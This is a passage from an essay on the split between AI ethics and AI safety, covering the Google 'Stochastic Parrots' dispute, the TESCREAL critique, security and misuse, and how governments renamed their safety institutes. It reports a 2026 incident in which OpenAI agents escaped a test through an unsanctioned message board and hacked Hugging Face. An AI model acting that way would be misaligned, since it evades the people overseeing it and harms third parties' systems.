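Asaro thinks "ethics" may be the wrong word even for the research he admires, because it suggests individual conduct, while many of the field's concerns are about justice. He describes the newer work as aiming for "data justice" or "algorithmic justice", and one of its main conferences, FAccT, has accountability in its name but not ethics. *Whose Safety?* repeats another complaint, that AI ethics took from Western philosophy a habit of treating harm as a speculative question with a universal answer. But Asaro also credits the term's vagueness for its success, since companies, philosophers and activists could all promote AI ethics while meaning different things by it. Like "AI safety", the term is too loose to be a boundary object in Star's sense.

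### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google

Many of the field's leading researchers worked for the companies whose technology they studied. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Brain, the research group that had produced most of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In 2020 Gebru worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several colleagues on a paper about large language models, which learn to predict words from huge quantities of text. Google's search engine already used one of these models, BERT.

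Bender and colleagues argued that developers were collecting more text than they could examine. The training data for GPT-2, for example, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The developers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but probably also pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers plan for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document.

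Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it combines sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning. Readers still assume that someone meant what the text says. A person who writes something false or abusive is responsible for it, but a model's text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. They also considered misuse, such as filling extremist message boards with invented supporters. One of their remedies was the "pre-mortem", a method safety engineers would find familiar, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

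"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected to the environmental harm of larger models, mainly on grounds of fairness. Residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, were unlikely to benefit from ever larger models of English. By one estimate, an elaborate method of designing and training a model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. That was an extreme case; training BERT once took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States.

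Another of their arguments now looks weaker. They held that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these systems, and doubted that so much research on large models would bring it closer. Larger models have since done work that seemed to require understanding in 2021. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for instance, used one to assess the full text of more than 3,500 research papers on AI. People can still dispute whether this is understanding, but it is harder to call the research that produced these models misdirected. The objections about undocumented data and unaccountable text do not depend on that argument, because they apply to capable models too.

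In late November 2020, after the paper was submitted to a conference, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google employees. By Gebru's account, as Simonite reports it, the paper had already passed internal review, and nobody would tell her who now objected. On Thanksgiving Day, her manager read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws, because Kacholia had told him not to send it. According to the list, the paper was too bleak, and Google had designed its own language models to avoid the problems it described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google would set up a more transparent process for later research and disclose who had reviewed the paper. If Google refused, she would leave after making sure her team could manage.

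On the same day, Gebru wrote to a mailing list for women in Google Brain. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints her message and one that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, sent to staff. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she wrote, there was "zero accountability" for the results. She also said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that for two months she had heard nothing from them except requests for updates.

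Dean wrote that reviewers received the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for comments. He said a team then judged it below standard because it overlooked recent research on making language models more efficient and less biased. He described Gebru's conditions as demands and wrote that Google accepted her resignation.

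Gebru maintained that Google had fired her. She had made a conditional offer to leave later, but Google ended her employment immediately. Kacholia wrote to her, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", and criticised her message to the mailing list.

The disagreement over timing may be smaller than it looks, because policy staff could have known about the project for months and still received the finished paper late. Dean's scholarly objection is easier to check. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references. It did cite research on smaller models and on measuring bias, but its authors thought these efforts insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the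 literature review".

The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), credit Margaret Mitchell and three other collaborators whose names are missing from the published version. Mitchell had also lost her job by the time the paper appeared (Fortune, 2021). According to Simonite's sources, she had used a script to search her work email for notes on discrimination. Google accused her of removing confidential documents.

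Gebru called Google's treatment of the paper "the most fundamental silencing" in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Vice saw the episode as showing the limits of trying to influence a company from within. Simonite contrasted AI with chemicals and mining, where independent experts are sceptical of industry-funded research on pollution. In AI, corporate researchers were central to the study of harm. One Google employee told him that resistance to research increased as the work came closer to search and advertising. Bender, who had tenure, could speak openly about the paper, but she asked journalists not to name her co-authors at Google because they might face repercussions.

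One dispute cannot show how often companies suppress research, and Dean noted that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues. But a company that can block publication may rarely need to, because its researchers can guess which subjects to avoid. By asking for identified reviewers and a clear procedure, Gebru tried to protect scientific autonomy, which is Gieryn's third use of boundary-work. The boundary in this case was between researchers and their employer and did not involve AI safety. Gebru later founded DAIR, a research institute outside the industry.

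### The argument from eugenics

Gebru had once written that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres turned this into a historical argument. They traced many companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and placed much of AI safety in the same group.

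They called the family TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropianism is an optimistic branch of transhumanism. Modern cosmists hope that humans and their machine descendants will spread through space. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence and transform the world. Rationalism here means a community that tries to improve its members' reasoning and was much influenced by Yudkowsky. Longtermists give great weight to the people who may live in the distant future.

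*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's article and its evidence, which included the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres began with Francis Galton and other early eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Genetic engineering led to a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, because it promised improvement within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, since twentieth-century eugenicists developed the idea. Globaia's notes on the article date the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the organised movement to the late 1980s.

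Besides this ancestry, Gebru and Torres found overlapping membership and a shared expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. They also documented a preoccupation with IQ and quoted discriminatory remarks by prominent members. They argued that billionaires with these views had put tens of billions of dollars into the movement and so helped make artificial general intelligence a research goal. In their view, this led to systems that had no defined purpose and harmed marginalised groups, and it let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for the products they sold.

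A genealogy like this can help explain a field's priorities. Founders influence whom a field recruits, which donors support it and which questions its members think worth asking. People who join because they care about the survival of humanity may pay less attention to harm that threatens only some groups. Some prominent advocates openly rank the problems this way. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

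Neither of them needed eugenics to reach this conclusion. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may rank it first because it would harm everyone. *Whose Safety?* nevertheless uses the genealogy to argue that safety researchers neglect anti-Black harm because of the field's intellectual roots. The neglect might also come from the researchers' technical training, or from the division of labour that Amodei defended. One way to separate these explanations would be to compare safety researchers who came from effective altruism with those who came from ordinary computer science. If intellectual roots matter, the first group should neglect such harm more.

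The history cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Galton also introduced correlation into statistics, and researchers now use it to measure discrimination. A warning about AI can likewise be correct even if the people who first spread it had objectionable views. The concern also did not begin with the transhumanist movement, since Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. But the history does affect how much weight to give to agreement among safety researchers. If people join the field because they already believe in the danger, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who began with no opinion.

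Profit is a simpler explanation for the race to build artificial general intelligence. The AI Now Institute, itself critical of the industry, points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. Investors can want those profits without believing in transhumanism. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working towards the goal do not share the ideologies, but still hold that the ideologies drive the race.

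Critics of the argument object to the grouping. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the beliefs as loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. The label also covers people who disagree about whether to build the technology. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* links to an article in which Torres compares effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and calls their visions of the future "more or less identical". Even if that is right, a shared vision does not explain why one group urges caution and the other speed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that the field's founders had malign intentions. They also warn against dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do.

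Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on history. In their abstract, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Buolamwini and Gebru could audit Microsoft's gender classifier because it performed one task. Testers can look for particular faults in a system that is supposed to do anything, but they cannot test every way people will use it. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. Yampolskiy and Fox, who belong to the tradition that Gebru and Torres criticise, had similar doubts about proving a general intelligence safe.

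## Security defined as defence against deliberate harm, and the word governments adopted

Security specialists assume that someone wants to cause harm and will work to bring it about. By contrast, nobody wants the cleaning robot to break the vase, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not suggest that Microsoft wanted its program to misclassify darker-skinned women. The security assumption changes what counts as good enough. Suppose a face recognition program opens a door to the wrong person once in a million attempts. That may be acceptable if the errors occur at random, but not if a burglar can find out which patterned glasses cause the error and wear them every night.

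### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them

In a footnote to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues distinguished two kinds of deliberate harm. They used "security" for attacks on a legitimate machine learning system, such as a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition program. They used "abuse" for attacks made with a system an adversary controls, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. Most people now call this misuse. The owner of a face recognition program can defend it by retraining it or posting a guard at the door. The website's owner cannot retrain the criminal's program, so some of the defence has to come from the people who built that program or published the methods behind it.

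*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered both kinds of attack. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and its 26 authors included Amodei and Yampolskiy. It contrasted its subject with AI safety, which it treated as dealing with unintended harm, and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

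Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the work an attack requires. In spear phishing, a criminal writes a deceptive message for one victim. This works better than sending the same crude message to millions of people, but the research and writing take time, which limits how many people a criminal can target. A program that does both removes much of that limit. Brundage and colleagues expected more people to become capable of such attacks and to aim them at more targets. They also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as one with a swarm of thousands of tiny drones.

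Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. The political category overlaps with AI ethics because it includes mass surveillance, profiling and repression. They could include these because they defined malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and judged harm from the victim's point of view. A government can be the attacker under that definition. They were especially worried about authoritarian states, but thought that propaganda and faked video could also damage public debate in democracies.

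Researchers did not place bias consistently in these classifications. In 2016 Amodei treated the racist labels in Google's photo software as an accident. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues, including Amodei, called algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse and said it had so far received more attention than deliberate attacks.

Brundage and colleagues advised AI researchers to adopt practices from computer security, including red teaming, in which people attack their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses, and telling a developer about a flaw before telling the public. They also suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, and that developers might license access to a powerful system while keeping control of the system itself. The American panel that Gieryn studied had defended basic research against such controls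 in 1982, whereas Brundage and colleagues were asking researchers to consider imposing some on themselves.

### Harm without a fault or an attacker

Brundage and colleagues left out mass unemployment and races in which competitors neglect safety to get ahead, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". A year later one of those colleagues, Dafoe, addressed the omission with the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). They objected that people who divide risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives affect the technology.

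Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before 1914. On one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. They applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

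Zwetsloot and Dafoe had firmer evidence from a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system, but better vision software would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They recommended regulation and legal liability, and wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy.

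The Uber case can also count against a separate structural category, because engineers who disable a brake to make a product look good may just be negligent. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant took the original post to mean that a catastrophe caused by negligence is neither an accident nor misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Researchers in AI ethics have reason to share that worry, because they want to know who answers for a harm. But a harm can have structural causes and still be someone's fault. A court can hold Uber liable, and a regulator can change the rules so that its competitors have less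 reason to do the same.

One incident is hard to classify even with the structural category added. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British minister for AI, and asked what the government intends to do about it.

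For OpenAI this was an accident, because it did not intend the harmful behaviour, but for Hugging Face it was a break-in. It was not "abuse" in the sense of the 2016 footnote, since no adversary controlled the agents. But the agents adapted to the defence as Lin and colleagues' adversary does, at least enough to find a channel that their testers had not closed. The technical reason for using security tools therefore applied, although no person meant any harm. Hugging Face needed the same protection it would need against a human intruder, while OpenAI also had to learn why its agents had acted as they did, which is a problem for alignment researchers. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, which are questions about structure in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

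### What governments meant by "safety"

Governments adopted the word "safety" before "security", and they used it for very different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The first principle of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was "Safe and Effective Systems". Safety there was close to its ordinary engineering meaning of keeping the risks of normal use acceptable, but the harms included discrimination. The remedies included independent audits and limits on data use. SB 1047, a bill California's legislature considered in 2024, concerned models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

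A hiring program that unfairly rejected women could therefore be safe under SB 1047 and unsafe under the Blueprint. A model could also meet the Blueprint's standards and still help someone cause a catastrophe. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, between the publication of these two texts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already asked the government for an "expansive" definition of safety that covered accidents, misuse, structural harm and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The summit's stated scope included much of AI ethics. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that its discussion paper sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with bias and disruption to jobs among the societal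 harms.

Many participants and observers still saw it as a meeting about catastrophe. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, challenged that emphasis in a speech on 1 November. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Wang quotes her best-known example, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

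The man in Harris's example means to do harm, so it is a case of misuse and fits a definition based on deliberate attack. Harris shifted the focus from harm to all of humanity to harm to one person. People often cite the speech as a defence of AI ethics against AI safety, but a biased hiring program, which has no attacker, would have been a harder test of how broad "safety" should be.

Some critics thought "safety" already covered too much. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched the word to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI with workplaces, where the American agency that protects workers from injury does not police discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. The comparison supports having separate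 agencies but not neglecting discrimination, because American workers can take that complaint to a different agency.

Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, objected to the word for another reason, fearing that calling a problem "safety" would limit the remedies people asked for. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration. The administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this made police violence seem lawful by contrast, and reformers ended up improving police procedure. Chen thought that AI campaigners might likewise win audits and reporting rules while companies went on collecting data and weakening the position of workers. A precedent from seventy years earlier cannot prove that this will happen, and the audits in the Blueprint could have exposed practices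 that campaigners then opposed. But his concern explains why some people in AI ethics did not want "safety" to include their subject.

Wang was more hopeful and called AI safety a boundary object, because groups that disagree about what it means can still cooperate under it. He pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign developers. The order fits Star's definition of a boundary object better than the phrase "AI safety" does, since officials and campaigners with different concerns could each find a part of the order to work on.

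Fearnley and Habli explain the breadth of "safety" as a case of concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam used in 2016 when he argued that concepts of harm tend to expand. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word then spread horizontally to new kinds of case, such as adults at work and messages online, and vertically to milder ones, such as a single unintended act. For "safety", Fearnley and Habli start from engineering standards, where a safe system is one without unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that in AI the word spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to effects on mood and mental wellbeing, such as compulsive use of social media.

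On this account, both the typical concern of AI ethics and the founding concern of AI safety are additions to what an engineer would call safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this broader meaning is good or bad overall. They say it can encourage developers to state exactly which harms they have considered, but can also make it harder to test a system for safety and to see what a developer has sacrificed for safety. They also cite a warning about "safetywashing", in which developers present a more capable model as a safer one.

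They rely on selected texts and do not count how people used the word over time, and their evidence supports some parts of the expansion better than others. Yampolskiy was already writing about uncontrollable machines in 2011, so existential risk was not a later addition to AI safety. It looks new only in comparison with the older engineering meaning. The evidence that the term expanded to include fairness is stronger. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related but separate problem in 2016, and by 2023 the British government was listing it under safety.

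### How the British and American institutes changed their names

Britain reversed part of that expansion on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. That work is close to Harris's example, and it shows that a security-based definition can include intentional harm to individuals.

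Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's earlier statements do not fully support this. Fearnley and Habli quote one that included "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. But that statement described what the institute intended to do, and Hogarth may have been right about how its scientists spent their time. If so, the government mainly withdrew a promise to work on bias and discrimination, rather than ending work already under way.

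Ten days later Kyle (2025) defended the narrower remit in a letter to Onwurah. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. These were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and its AI assurance work, which was meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the team's work did not focus on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

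There is a good argument behind that phrase. A chemist can measure whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, and almost everyone agrees that it should not give such help. People disagree much more about what a fair model would do, and technical skill gives a government scientist no special authority to decide. A body may also test weapons risks better if it does not have to test everything else.

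The institute's remit still extended beyond attacks by people. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government then offered grants of up to £200,000 for research that included the "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. Much of that is alignment research under another name. In Abbott's terms, officials had claimed jurisdiction over a problem without a human attacker. Calling it security also brought useful allies, since the institute's partners now included the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and the National Cyber Security Centre.

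Critics focused on what the government had dropped. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned". A statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* argued that the change could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed, and that it was unclear who would deal with them if the institute did not. It cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination. Kyle had relied on the same report, but for its warning about risks from the models themselves.

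Kyle's answer to the critics depends on the other programmes doing equivalent work. He did not say that either would test the most advanced models for discrimination in the way the institute tests them for dangerous knowledge. The institute already has access to those models, so it could probably add such tests more easily than a new body could start them.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, raised a concern separate from bias in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). She noted that AI companies were selling their models for military use just as the institute was drawing closer to the defence establishment. Such models have security flaws that may let an adversary extract sensitive data. She feared that "security" would bring only superficial checks, giving the models official approval before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators who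 were independent of industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, Amodei's present company, to explore using its AI in public services. The agreement does not prove that the institute's tests are weak, but it gives ministers an interest in favourable results.

The United States moved further from the word "safety". In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the American AI Safety Institute, had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the AI Safety Institute's outside partners. The revised instructions reportedly dropped a term from each of the rival fields and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

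*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) explained the change. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and malign influence in foreign systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The department's list of CAISI's tasks mentions neither discrimination nor the possibility that people lose control of an American system.

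Safety researchers have a particular reason to object to the word "demonstrable". It suits tests of what a model can already do, such as whether it can help with a cyber-attack, but it suits the study of future systems less well, because a researcher cannot demonstrate the behaviour of a model that nobody has built. The argument for the word is that officials who may test for any imaginable risk can hold up products without evidence. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both can be partly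 right, since CAISI kept testing for weapons and cyber risks while its stated purpose changed.

### Human control and the wording of late 2026

By late 2026 the British institute had moved to the Cabinet Office and was describing its subject more broadly than Kyle had. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced ...", a phrase that is not limited to deliberate harm. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as a body that kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but had to be cautious as calls for regulation grew.

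On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The institute had told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yampolskiy and Fox had the same worry about machines that redesign themselves, but now an institute with "security" in its name was raising it.

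Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Disclosure:** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
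- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can examine how developers manage those risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's office calls this an agreement on "AI safety", so the older word is in use again alongside the institute's newer one. The principles clearly cover loss of control and misuse. The demand for disclosure and outside checks also meets part of Khlaaf's objection and would apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Funding is going mainly to the same concerns. The government's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

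None of the four principles mentions discrimination, privacy or a person's right to contest a decision. A generous reader could include these under public benefit, or under the requirement that AI do "what we want", but that leaves open who "we" are. In his announcement, Burnham said that the speed and nature of an attack days earlier on the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, suggested the use of AI. The government ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. But if the same department used an AI system that wrongly refused a disabled person's claim, with no attacker and no loss of control, the compact's wording would not clearly give that person anyone to appeal to.

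## The view that safety and ethics are one subject

An AI system that wrongly refuses a disabled person's welfare claim and an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers both harm people. Some researchers think this similarity matters more than the differences between the two cases, and that one field should study both.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

In the late 2010s people often explained the split by saying that one community worried about present-day AI and the other about AI in the distant future. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was the wrong focus. He argued that they could reconcile because both cared about AI, and he proposed a different division, between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who develop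 it for society's benefit.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) thought it was a mistake to treat near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Present choices about research, policy and collaboration could affect long-term outcomes, so people concerned with the distant future had reason to follow work on current problems, and people concerned with current problems could use the other community's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, a regulator that learns to audit hiring programs gains staff and legal powers that it could later use on much more capable systems. This is a good reason for the communities to read each other's work, but people in separate fields can do that too, as historians and economists do.

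Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the categories "near-term" and "long-term". They noticed that some definitions put the two terms on different scales. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, a harm that today's kind of AI will first cause in thirty years is neither near-term nor long-term.

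Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions that the two terms run together. Each is a scale, and a project can fall anywhere along it. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, for example, is at one end of the scale for extremity because he chose to focus on extreme risks. The table places one project on each scale:

| Dimension | Scale | Project | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | From current AI to much more advanced AI | Yampolskiy and Fox's search for goals that survive self-redesign | Much more advanced AI |
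| Impacts | From immediate effects to effects far in the future | A study of whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible | Far in the future |
| Certainty | From well-understood problems to speculative ones | *Gender Shades* | Well understood |
| Extremity | From effects of any size to only the largest | Dafoe's agenda for AI governance | Only the largest |

Neither label fits the study of inequality. It concerns AI that already exists, but the effects are distant, the answer is uncertain and the number of people affected could be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such questions, and said that their own work mostly concerned the later effects of fairly simple systems. They also placed organisations on the first two scales. The AI Now Institute studied the immediate effects of current AI, while the Centre for the Governance of AI at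 Oxford studied the long-term effects of AI at every level of capability.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that certainty and extremity help explain why people choose different problems. The two often conflict because the most extreme outcomes tend to be the hardest to know about, and they suggest that this conflict may be a central cause of the divide. Moral views also matter, since someone who believes in helping the worst-off first may choose to work on social justice whatever they think about speculative risks.

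The labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

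Labels based on time, such as "long-term" and "present", also go out of date. Research on AI agents that break out of their test environments counted as long-term in 2020, but the same research addressed a present issue after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

These arguments make a strong case against the two labels but a weaker one against having two fields. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that their dimensions are related, and they did not count how many projects fall between the extremes. If most projects on current AI also concern immediate and well-understood effects, "near-term" describes them well enough. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state their assumptions and to find out why others had chosen different problems, but they did not want everyone to have the same priorities.

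### A definition based on harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, defining AI safety as all and only research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, regardless of its method, the size of the harm, or when the harm occurs.

They identify two tendencies in the field that conflict with this definition. Many researchers describe AI safety as if it dealt only or mainly with catastrophe. In 2024, for example, David Dalrymple and colleagues described "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems would threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Counting only those methods would exclude from the field proposals to license AI models according to the computing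 power used to train them, as well as Bostrom's theoretical arguments.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count Amodei and colleagues among the researchers who state a definition close to their own. Amodei and colleagues offer weaker support than this suggests, because they wrote about unintended harm, which excludes fraud committed with a model that works as the fraudster intends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers every harm, so it would change the field more than they suggest.

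They defend the change by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. They say it should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that it should help to reduce harm.

For the first purpose, they point out that safety researchers include philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and programmers who build detectors for unusual inputs. These people share the aim of preventing harm but no method. A definition based on catastrophe explains less, because most technical safety researchers experiment on existing models with methods that apply to small harms as well as large ones. It also hides the causes that different harms share. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so learning how to remove one kind of output may teach researchers something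 about removing the other.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and advisers solely by how much they would help reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They argue that both restrictions would make a community less effective, because its members would reject some useful projects without examining them. In their example, two papers report similar and equally good experiments on an existing model, but only one includes a paragraph about future superintelligence. The community concerned only with catastrophic harm would count only that paper as safety research. Most people who write such paragraphs will already accept the community's assumptions.

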